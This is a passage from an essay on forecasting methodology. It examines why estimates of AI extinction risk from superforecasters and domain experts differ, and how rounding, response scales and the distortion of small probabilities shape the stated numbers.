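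The written reasons do not establish the size of the gap either. In the sceptic's example above, raising the probability of each of the four steps from 18% to 32% multiplies the result by ten, and few people could justify choosing one figure over the other. The sceptics' final forecasts differed by a factor of 20,000, far more than the factor of 167 between the two groups' medians. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which suggests that two people could be equally alarmed and still write very different numbers.

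Spending more time on a question could also change the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what the risk of existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on this, their median was 37%, well above their usual 25%. When they spent about an hour on it, their median was 17%, below their usual estimate. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

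Forecasters may also interpret a request for a probability in different ways. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you know has a star on at least one side and might have stars on as many as four. You might reasonably answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are of rolling a star, but 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. Two people who know the same things about the die could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of four.

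## The view that nobody can give usable probabilities this small

Sceptics doubt that forecasters have beliefs precise enough to measure. People who blame the answer form for the gap and people who see a real disagreement in it both assume that they do. Sceptics think a superforecaster who wrote 0.38% could have written 0.1% or 2% just as sincerely, because nothing that person knows favours one figure over the others. The XPT's medians would then be a poor guide to anything beyond what people typed. Sceptics have several arguments for this view, and some apply much more strongly to a forecast of one in a million than to a forecast of 3%.

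### Learning without feedback

People learn to judge probabilities by comparing their forecasts with what happened. A forecaster who keeps saying 70% and is right half the time can notice the problem within a few dozen questions. This feedback stops working for probabilities far below 1%. Someone who forecasts a hundred separate 1-in-1,000 events has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them happen, and would almost certainly see none if the probability of each were 1 in 1,000,000.

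Karger told 80,000 Hours that there is "no research, or very little research" on whether people forecast accurately at low probabilities. They may be unable to tell one in a trillion from one in a billion, or either from 1%. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two panels' answers.

The superforecasters' records don't help much in judging whether they can estimate probabilities this small. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the tournaments that made their reputations used questions the organisers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of being answered yes. Tetlock led much of that research, yet the paper concedes that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the research's methods to help less and less as events get rarer, and adds that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. Karger and colleagues wanted participants in tournaments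 on existential risk to practise first in simulated worlds, on what they call "micro-probability judgments (below 1%)".

Karger described the pessimistic response as throwing out all the numbers. He prefers to study how to get better ones, since people make decisions based on such forecasts anyway. Until better numbers exist, he suggests that analysts run their calculations with both 0.3% and 3%, and treat the conclusion as uncertain if it depends on which figure they use.

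### No frequency to check against

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Two writers responded by criticising the practice of quoting such numbers, for different reasons.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She objects that there is no data behind it. Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flying, but AI has never caused an extinction, so even a good method would have no data to use. She quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". She makes the same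 objection to the XPT, where answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. Taking a median doesn't help, she argues, because it only turns many baseless numbers into one.

If Shendruk is right, Hubinger's 10% is as worthless as an estimate of one in a million, so her objection has little to do with small probabilities in particular. It also proves less than she wants, because people can forecast many political events with skill even though those events have no frequency either. Tetlock and colleagues report that on more than 400 geopolitical questions over four years, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores (a measure of squared error) were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. Unlike questions about extinction, those questions were answered soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. Shendruk says that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's, but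 the claim in the survey of AI researchers she quotes is only that experts often forecast poorly.

Tetlock's solution to vague forecasts was to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) points out that waiting is no use if the outcome is everyone's death. He thinks forecasting works well where data are plentiful, as with traffic and weather, and he sees some promise in a project that forecasts AI disasters of many sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe the smaller disasters, which may teach them something about the larger ones. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that this kind of extrapolation can work for AI, because there are too few deaths to establish a trend and any trend would describe current systems, when the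 worry is about future ones.

Harford mainly asks whether the "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about regulating AI. He thinks even an accurate forecast can miss what matters, and gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast demand for computing power without asking whether customers would want mainframes or laptops.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, have a mathematical version of that complaint. Let X be the number of deaths and K a threshold. The expected harm from events above the threshold is

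K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

Getting P(X > K) right gives a forecaster only the first term. In wars and pandemics the second term can be far larger, because the worst events far exceed the threshold. This is a fair criticism of the XPT's questions on catastrophe, where a plague that killed 800 million people and one that killed 7 billion would both count as a yes. It is a much weaker criticism of the questions on extinction. When K is nearly everyone alive, the death toll can hardly exceed it, so the second term almost vanishes unless you count future generations.

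Lohn (2026), whose CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* includes the starred die example, takes a milder position than any of these critics. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants policymakers to supplement probabilities with other tools for handling uncertainty.

### Numbers that express an attitude

A person may also give a number to show where they stand. Harford notes that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own estimate Shendruk lists as above 95%, compares the number's social role to "some sort of weird astrological sign" and complains that people demand it from others who have no training in calibration. Khan's 15%, which she offered as an optimist, looks like a number given to show where she stands. If the panels gave their answers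 for the same reason, 3% would mean "worried" and 0.38% "not very worried", and the ratio between them would be meaningless.

This explanation fits interviews better than it fits the XPT. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and people who only wanted to signal a lack of worry would have had no reason to vary their answers so much. The superforecasters may still have put the probabilities in the right order but got their sizes badly wrong.

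### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert can calculate a tiny probability, and even then there is reason to distrust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the reasoning is sound. Then

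P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, so P(X|A) = 10⁻⁹. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The case where the reasoning is right then adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

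The same two allowances for error have very different effects on other calculated risks:

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 | 2-fold |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | 1,000-fold |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million | 10³⁴-fold |

The last row is a real example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Once a calculated risk is far below one in a million, lowering it further has almost no effect.

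One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also discuss a safety analysis of an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. The analysis did contain a mistake, because physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the accelerator had run for five years, and their new limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument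 can still have a true conclusion, which is why P(X|not A) is so hard to estimate.

Having several independent arguments for safety reduces the problem, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. Defenders of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it produced would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be harmless for other reasons, and that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. Ord and colleagues also allow for error in their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

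This doesn't mean that the XPT's answers should be higher. The organisers asked for the probability of extinction, P(X), and a careful forecaster would already have allowed for being wrong, so adding another allowance would count the same doubt twice. But nobody knows how many participants made that allowance, and the formula shows that a very low answer, like the sceptics' 0.1% in the adversarial collaboration, requires confidence that much higher figures are wrong. For extinction by AI before 2030, a superforecaster at the group's median can give at most a 0.5% chance that the experts' median is right. For 2100 the limit is about 13%, which is much easier to defend.

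### Treating the smaller number as the larger

According to Morris, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if nobody is sure forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a 0.000001% forecast of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%. For extinction, that raises the expected deaths from 80 to 80,000. The argument assumes that failing to take a necessary precaution, which could lead to human extinction, is worse than taking an unnecessary one, which wastes money.

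Tetlock and colleagues reply that a strong precautionary rule lets anyone with a frightening enough story veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Someone has to decide which stories are too far-fetched, and that person is judging probabilities whether or not they write them down. Ord and colleagues faced a similar worry about their own argument, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel.

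The same imprecision can also be a reason to round down, so it doesn't by itself settle which way to round. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* compares weak evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which is too coarse to distinguish 10.4 cm from 10.6 cm. The essay argues that when the evidence can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, a decision-maker may sometimes treat the probability as zero. It makes an exception when underestimating the chance of success is clearly the worse mistake, as with a missile of moderate cost that might deflect a killer asteroid. Rounding down looks better when the precaution could cause a disaster of its own, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards Earth.

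A commenter on Morris's post suspected, without data, that people write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% far more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything so unlikely. If so, rounding up would further exaggerate numbers that are already too high.

The panels' main figures for AI are too large for either rounding rule to matter, since even 0.38% is 380 times 0.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise calls the probabilities people claim for AI disaster "very far from tiny". It also defends using rough, contested estimates from experts, arguing that doing nothing is a choice too.

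### Estimates built from parts

People can estimate some tiny probabilities very well. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that lotteries depend on this. If a player picks six numbers from 49, the chance of matching all six is 1 in 13,983,816, and the organisers know this without holding millions of draws.

Engineers can do something similar with machines. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) puts the failure rate of jet engines at roughly one per 400,000 flight hours. If two engines failed independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in 160 billion hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the observed rate for one engine, though it is too low for any airline to observe. But the calculation depends on the failures being independent. If one failure in a thousand had a cause that also stopped the other engine, such as contaminated fuel, both would fail about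 once in 400 million hours, which is 400 times as often. Wrongly assuming independence is another case of the problem of faulty reasoning, but here engineers can search past failures for shared causes.

Among extinction risks, splitting the question into parts works best for asteroids. Ord and colleagues cite an annual probability of about one in a billion for a large impact, and Lewis gives between one in a million and one in ten million per century for a "planet killer". The two estimates roughly agree, and both draw on a record of past impacts. For AI, forecasters have to guess at the parts too, such as whether researchers will solve alignment. Splitting the question can expose a forecaster's reasoning, but it doesn't supply the missing data on how often such events happen.

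Lewis mainly argues that people already act on such risks. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience, and inspectors check buildings that collapse perhaps once in a million years of use. He is answering people who think a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is too small to bother with, and his examples are convincing against that view. They are less help in defending the XPT, because the rates for crashes and collapses come largely from counting past cases.

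### How much precision a decision needs

Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. Tetlock and colleagues had already given an example with a larger change. They asked what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%. Even a rough forecast could be useful in that case.

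A rough forecast can also distinguish 3% from one in a million, since 3% is 30,000 times larger. Even if each figure were wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the first would be at least 0.03% and the second at most 0.01%. This defence holds only if forecasters' answers are much steadier than the public's were when FRI changed how it asked the question.

Measuring the gap between the panels takes much more precision than showing that both think the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 is far above one in a million. The gap for 2100 would close if the experts' median were about 2.8 times too high and the superforecasters' about 2.8 times too low. For 2030, each median would have to be off by a factor of about 14. A sceptic could therefore accept that both groups think the risk by 2100 is far above one in a million and still disregard the ratio between their answers.

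## How people round small probabilities, and what rounding does to a median

Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 0.3% but writes 1% has more than tripled it. Rounding alone can therefore put an answer off by a factor of 2.8, which is how wrong each panel's median would have to be to close the gap between the panels on the risk of extinction from AI by 2100.

### From a belief to a written number

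A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.3% might write any of these instead:

- 0%, because that is the nearest whole percentage or because they treat anything so unlikely as impossible.
- 1%, because they never write a smaller number unless they mean zero. In that case 1% is their floor.
- 0.1% or 0.5%, because those are the round numbers nearby.
- The smallest number the form accepts, if that is above 0.3%.

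A forecasting website can force people to round small probabilities up. In June 2026, Metaculus, where people post and score forecasts, accepted answers from 0.1% to 99.9%. Users couldn't enter zero, but anyone who agreed with the superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by AI before 2030 had to enter a number at least a thousand times higher.

Answers can gather on a round number even without a high floor. In January 2025, 44 people had answered Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which uses the XPT's threshold for extinction. Their median was 1.0% and their mean was 19.1%. The forecasters near the median may have believed 1%, or they may have meant "small" and given the first small number they thought of. We can tell which only by looking at many answers from the same person.

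### Habits in a large survey

The Health and Retirement Study has asked older Americans about the chances of future events every two years since 1992. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) uses the seven surveys from 2002 to 2014, in which people answered in whole percentages from 0 to 100. Respondents gave about 107 answers each on average, enough to show how a person rounds.

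About half of the respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. So a person who says 40% or 50% but never 43% may still say 2% rather than round it. Even so, few answers were as precise as 2%, and a great many were 0% or 100%.

| Chance of | Answered 0% or 100% | Answered 1–24% or 76–99%, avoiding multiples of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving an inheritance within ten years | 75.5% | 1.4% |
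| Moving to a nursing home | 42.6% | 2.3% |
| Losing one's job within a year | 40.5% | 3.1% |
| Paying at least $8,000 in medical costs within a year | 26.0% | 7.1% |

The study counts answers of 0% and 100% together, but on the questions about nursing homes and lost jobs, most of the people who gave either answer presumably answered 0%. On a form with whole percentages, 0% is the closest answer to any probability below 0.5%, so it could mean "never" or 1 in 250.

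Giustinelli and colleagues replace each answer with a range based on the person's rounding habits. If someone rounds to the nearest 5% near the ends of the scale, their answer of 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5%. By the same reasoning, their 0% could mean anything up to 2.5%, a range that includes both panels' medians for extinction by AI before 2030 and the superforecasters' median for 2100. The researchers can't tell why people round. Some may do it to keep the answer simple, and others because they have only a vague idea of the chance. The researchers would rather let people with only a vague idea answer with a range.

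Rounding habits were fairly stable, with about 80% of people staying in the same rounding category or moving to a neighbouring one between survey waves. This makes it more plausible that XPT participants also carried a habit from question to question, which would help explain why those who gave high answers on one risk tended to give high answers on others. People with more education and better scores on cognitive tests rounded less, so the XPT's panels probably round less than this sample. But the survey asked about nothing as unlikely as extinction, and someone who carefully chooses between 2% and 3% may have no habit for choosing between 0.02% and 0.03%.

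### What forecasters lose when someone rounds for them

Forecasters in tournaments round too. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts, and other multiples of five made up another 25%. About 19% of all forecasts were 0% or 100%. Many of those may have been sensible, because people could update a forecast until shortly before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly certain.

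To test whether the finer numbers carried information, the researchers divided the scale into equal bands, moved every forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much the average Brier score worsened.

| Forecasters | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% worse | 17.8% worse | 48.6% worse |
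| Superforecasters | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were so low to begin with and because a few questions raise the averages. With seven bands, their median loss was about 10%. They still lost far more than anyone else, so their exact numbers were informative.

The difference was greatest at the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven bands turned every forecast from 0% to 14% into about 7%. This made the superforecasters' scores for such forecasts 32% worse at the median, but it made forecasters' scores as a whole 0.5% better. Many ordinary forecasters had evidently given low numbers too confidently, so moving those numbers towards the middle did not hurt their scores. If domain experts use low numbers as ordinary forecasters do, their answers contain less information than the superforecasters' at the low end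 of the scale, which is where the XPT compares them.

However, the experiment shows only that the superforecasters' low answers were better than 7%, not that they could tell 1% from 0.1%. Friedman and colleagues also worked out how many equal bands each person could divide the probability scale into before finer numbers stopped measurably improving accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bands, each about nine percentage points wide. The XPT's 3% and 0.38% would both fall in the lowest band.

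An analyst can add a floor after forecasters have finished. In the same study, Friedman and colleagues changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% so they could check their results with a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens.

### Numbers below one percent

Some people can't estimate very small proportions accurately, so they don't have the right number in mind to round. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002) showed 80 psychology students screens of 50,000 black and white dots for two seconds. White dots made up between 0.01% and 1% of the total, and the students estimated the share either as a decimal or as 1 in X.

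Both groups guessed too high. For students using the 1-in-X format, the average fitted curve gives an estimate of about 2% when the true proportion is 1%, and more than 0.1% when it is 0.01%. In a later experiment with another 80 students, the screens showed one of three proportions. When the true proportion was 0.2%, the students' average estimate was about 5%.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether students overestimated small proportions because they saw more white dots than there were. They reversed the task, giving students a number and asking them to add white dots to a black screen until the proportion matched. Students who saw too many white dots should have stopped too early, but they added too many, so they erred upwards in both tasks. The researchers concluded that people's responses are biased away from very small proportions, whatever they see. If the same applies to forecasts,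 it would raise stated risks without anyone consciously choosing a floor.

People made the most striking errors when they saw no dots. Cohen and colleagues asked 112 people to convert decimals into the 1-in-X format or the other way round. Of the 85 whose answers followed some pattern, 70 got the order backwards, so that larger proportions became smaller ones. They reused the digits, turning 0.0074 into 1 in 7,400, for example, when the right answer is about 1 in 135. A person who thinks the risk is 0.9% and makes this mistake would write 1 in 9,000, while someone who thinks it is 0.1% would write 1 in 1,000, which happens to be correct. The first person's recorded estimate would then be one-ninth of the second's, when it should be nine times as high.

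Superforecasters convert probabilities routinely, and XPT participants answered in percentages, so they didn't need to convert. They may still have occasionally misplaced a decimal point, which changes an answer tenfold. Even among the 15 people who tried to convert properly, some answers were off by one or two orders of magnitude.

### Ignoring a risk or overpaying to avoid it

People also disagree about how much a small probability should count, even when they know it exactly. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, and varied the chance of the loss from 1% to 90%. The expected loss was $3.60 at 90% and four cents at 1%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where people split between bidding nothing and bidding far more than four cents.

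Raising the loss to $40 produced a similar split, and McClelland and colleagues found that the split lasted through 50 rounds of practice. Practice may not have taught participants much, because if each round carries an independent 1% chance of loss, a person has about a 61% chance of completing all 50 without a loss. Those who bid nothing and never had a loss would feel that they had been right.

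Earlier laboratory studies had found that people buy more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) gives one possible explanation, which is that people refuse to protect themselves against risks whose probability is below some threshold. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with much larger sums, in which many people again would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was left vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. The probability of extinction is about as vague as a probability can be, which suggests that people should overweight it more and neglect it less than a stated 1% chance in a lottery.

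An insurance bid differs from a forecast because someone can accept that the chance is 1% and pay a dollar for peace of mind. But a forecaster with no exact probability to start from may rely mostly on the feeling that a risk is negligible or dreadful. A panel's answers could then cluster at or near zero and at several percent, with few in between.

### The log-odds account of distortion

Psychologists have tried to describe these errors with a single curve. In 2012 Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed that people distort probabilities in a simple way on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, give the formula, which amounts to

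log(s / (1 − s)) = γ × log(b / (1 − b)) + β

Here b is the undistorted probability and s is the one a person perceives or acts on. For a forecast, b would be the forecaster's belief and s the number they enter on the form. The constant β raises or lowers every answer's odds by the same factor. The constant γ stretches or squeezes the scale. When γ is below 1, small probabilities come out too large and large ones too small.

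If γ = 0.5 and β = 0, the stated odds are the square root of the believed odds. A belief of 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. The square root of 999 is 31.6, so the stated odds are 1 to 31.6, or a probability of about 3.1%. A belief of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so it stays at 50%.

A shared γ below 1 shrinks the ratio between the groups' odds, as in the earlier example where people's real beliefs were the squares of the probabilities they wrote. A shared β doesn't change the ratio.

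A difference in γ can also make people who hold the same belief report different probabilities. If AI experts had γ = 0.5, superforecasters had γ = 0.8, and everyone believed that the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.1%, the experts would write 3.1% and the superforecasters 0.4%. The XPT medians were 3% and 0.38%. If everyone believed that the chance before 2030 was 1 in 25 million, the same values of γ would lead the experts to write 0.02% and the superforecasters 0.00012%. The XPT medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%.

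The two invented constants fit remarkably well here, but they don't work as well for nuclear weapons. Experts gave a 1% probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.5%. Undoing the distortion with the same constants changes those to 0.01% and 0.13%, which would mean that superforecasters actually think a catastrophe is about 13 times as likely as nuclear experts do. If that isn't true, nuclear experts must distort small probabilities much less than AI experts do. Nobody has measured γ for any of these groups, and if we could choose different constants for each group, we could use the formula to explain away almost any disagreement.

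γ may also not be a fixed trait. For very small probabilities the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the formula makes s roughly proportional to b raised to the power γ. Cohen and colleagues found a curve of this kind below 1%, but the power averaged about 0.6 for 1-in-X answers and about 1.2 for decimals. A true tenfold difference would therefore shrink to about fourfold with 1-in-X answers and grow to about fifteenfold with decimals.

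Later versions try to explain where the curve comes from. In *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, Zhang and colleagues propose that the mind can represent only a limited range of log-odds, and treats anything beyond the limit as if it were at the limit. A person whose limit was 1 in 1,000 would treat 1 in a million as if it were 1 in 1,000. Tong and colleagues instead suggest that the brain stores probabilities imprecisely and makes the best estimate it can from what it has stored, which pulls small values upwards. Their model was a better fit than the bounded model to the errors 86 people made when judging the percentage of coloured dots. Either model would explain why people overstate small probabilities, but judging dots on a screen is very different from judging the probability of human extinction.

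### How rounding changes the gap

A simple example shows how these habits can affect a comparison between two groups. Suppose the median belief is 0.2% in group A and 0.6% in group B, so the real gap is a factor of 3, and everyone follows the same rule when answering.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the belief exactly | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Round to the nearest whole percentage | 0% | 1% | infinite |
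| Never write less than 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Use the nearest of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% on a log scale | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

The two estimates differ by a modest 0.4 percentage points. Rounding to whole percentages turns them into 0% and 1%, which widens the gap to 1 point and makes the ratio between them infinite. A floor of 1% removes the difference entirely, and the third rounding rule widens it to 0.9 points.

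Which of these happens depends on where the beliefs lie relative to the rounding steps. If group B's median had been 0.4%, rounding to whole percentages would have given 0% for both groups and hidden the disagreement. Giustinelli and colleagues warn of similar "boundary mistakes" in the middle of the scale. If two people round to the nearest 25%, beliefs of 37% and 38% become 25% and 50%. The larger answer is then twice the smaller, but close to zero there is no limit to the ratio between the rounded answers.

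### Medians made of round numbers

The table is exact for medians because everyone follows the same rounding rule. A shared rule never puts a lower belief above a higher one, so with an odd number of people the middle person stays in the middle, and the median answer is the median belief after rounding. This can fail when people round differently. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but a rounding habit shared by about half the panel can change it. Suppose nine people all believe the risk is 0.4%. Five round to the nearest whole percentage and write 0%, while four avoid writing zero and put 1%. The median is 0%, but if one of the five had the other habit, it would be 1% with no change in anyone's belief.

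Clustering also makes a median look more certain than it is. A common way to get a 95% confidence interval for a median is to sort the answers and count inwards from both ends. With 30 answers, about the number of AI experts in the XPT, the interval runs from the 10th answer to the 21st. If all 12 of those answers are 1%, both ends of the interval are 1%, as if the group's view were known perfectly. But if people rounded to the nearest whole percentage, their beliefs could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Resampling the answers, another common method, doesn't help, because every new sample is drawn from the same rounded numbers.

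The opposite problem arises when the middle of the group falls between two popular values. Suppose 16 of the 30 wrote 0.1% and 14 wrote 1%. The median is 0.1%, but if two people switched to 1%, it would be 1%. The interval here runs from 0.1% to 1%, which shows how sensitive the median is. A reader who sees only the median can't tell how close it was to being ten times higher.

Replacing each answer with a range, as Giustinelli and colleagues do, better reflects the uncertainty that rounding creates. The median belief must lie between the median of the ranges' lower ends and the median of their upper ends. If these bounds were 0.5% and 1.5% for one panel and 0.15% and 0.25% for another, stated medians of 1% and 0.2% would suggest a fivefold gap, but the real gap could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. This doesn't account for the chance that a different set of experts would have answered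 differently.

In the smallest panels, chance affects the median more than rounding does. Each of the XPT's expert medians on pathogens came from seven answers, so a 95% confidence interval for the median has to run from the lowest answer to the highest. Those experts' median for engineered pathogens was 1%, which people also write when they only mean "small".

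## Whether response scales move trained forecasters and experts

FRI's new question format reduced the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands. People who think the question format produced the XPT's numbers suspect that a new format would also move experts and superforecasters, while people who see a real disagreement in those numbers expect little change. In experiments on ordinary people, changing the response scale can change an estimate a hundredfold. Psychologists and psychiatrists judging risks in their own field have also changed their answers, though by smaller factors, and those studies did not test superforecasters or AI researchers.

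### Experiments on ordinary respondents

People can know which of two risks is larger without knowing how large either one is. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people how deadly 20 illnesses and other conditions were, and gave each of four groups a different form. For influenza, the forms asked:

- how many people die out of every 100,000 who have it (form A)
- how many people died of it last year, given that 80 million had it (form B)
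- how many people have it and survive for each person who dies (form C)
- how many people have it and survive, given that 5,000 die in a normal year (form D)

Any of these answers can be converted into deaths per 100,000 sufferers. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's converted answers, so that a few enormous answers can't dominate the average.

| Condition | Form A | Form B | Form C | Form D | Official statistics |
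|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |

The groups largely agreed on the order of the 20 conditions, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their estimates sometimes differed by a factor of more than 100. The estimate for diabetes was seven times too high on form D and 15 times too low on form C.

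Form C is close to the 1-in-X format, since someone who names 99 survivors for each death puts the chance of dying at 1 in 100. It also produced the lowest estimates overall. Forms B and D gave people a statistic about each condition, which may have changed how they thought about it, so the fairest comparison is between A and C. For the median condition, the death rate estimated with form A was about 11 times the rate estimated with form C.

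The forms also changed the ratio between estimates of different risks. All four groups thought cancer deadlier than influenza, but by a factor of 28 on form A, 1,746 on form B, 6 on form C and 43 on form D. The official figures implied a factor of about 6,250. These ratios compare one group's answers to two questions, whereas the XPT's gap compares two groups' answers to one question. But a form that brings estimates of large and small risks closer together would also bring two groups' estimates closer together if both groups responded to it in the same way.

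In a second experiment, Fischhoff and MacGregor told people the correct answers for ten of the conditions and, an hour later, unexpectedly asked them to recall those answers. People remembered the exact figure only about one time in six, but having recently learned it made them depend much less on the form. Relative to the true death rates, the typical estimate had been about 37 times as high on form D as on form C. After people had seen the answers, the highest and lowest forms still differed, but by less than a factor of six.

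In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs tested whether the response scale matters less when people see a risk ladder (a list of reference events ordered by probability) or separate comparison risks. In three experiments, people estimated the probability of unlikely hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and neither the ladder nor the comparisons weakened this effect.

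The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more likely events changed less. But Persoskie and Downs found no sign that people's estimates agreed better with their ratings on other kinds of scale. Comparisons can therefore lower people's estimates without making them a better measure of which risks those people fear more.

The response format and the examples can each affect estimates separately, so the two EA Forum commenters who disagreed about FRI's public survey could both have been partly right. These experiments don't show how much of the public's 600,000-fold fall came from the format and how much from the examples.

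### When people know the probability

Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, controlled what people knew, whereas Fischhoff and MacGregor's respondents had to rely on what they already knew about disease. They showed 373 students in Germany how often invented drugs had side effects, then asked for the chance of a side effect on one of five scales. Each student saw 100 cases for each of eight drugs, one at a time for the first four drugs and all together in a picture for the other four. In each set of four, the true probabilities were 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% for some students and 42%, 45%, 50% and 60% for others.

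For each student and each round, the researchers calculated the correlation between the four true probabilities and the four answers. These are the medians:

| Response scale | Cases shown one at a time | Cases shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verbal categories, from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Numbers from 0 to 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Position on an unnumbered line | 0.88 | 0.97 |
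| "___ out of ___ cases" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Percentage | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Students who could write their own numbers did best, and it made little difference whether they wrote percentages or frequencies. Their estimates were also closer to the true values than those marked on the unnumbered line. A correlation alone wouldn't show this, because a student who doubled every true probability would still have a correlation of 1. The severity of the side effects didn't change what the students estimated, which is mild evidence against the idea that dread alone raises probability estimates, although none of the drugs threatened all of humanity.

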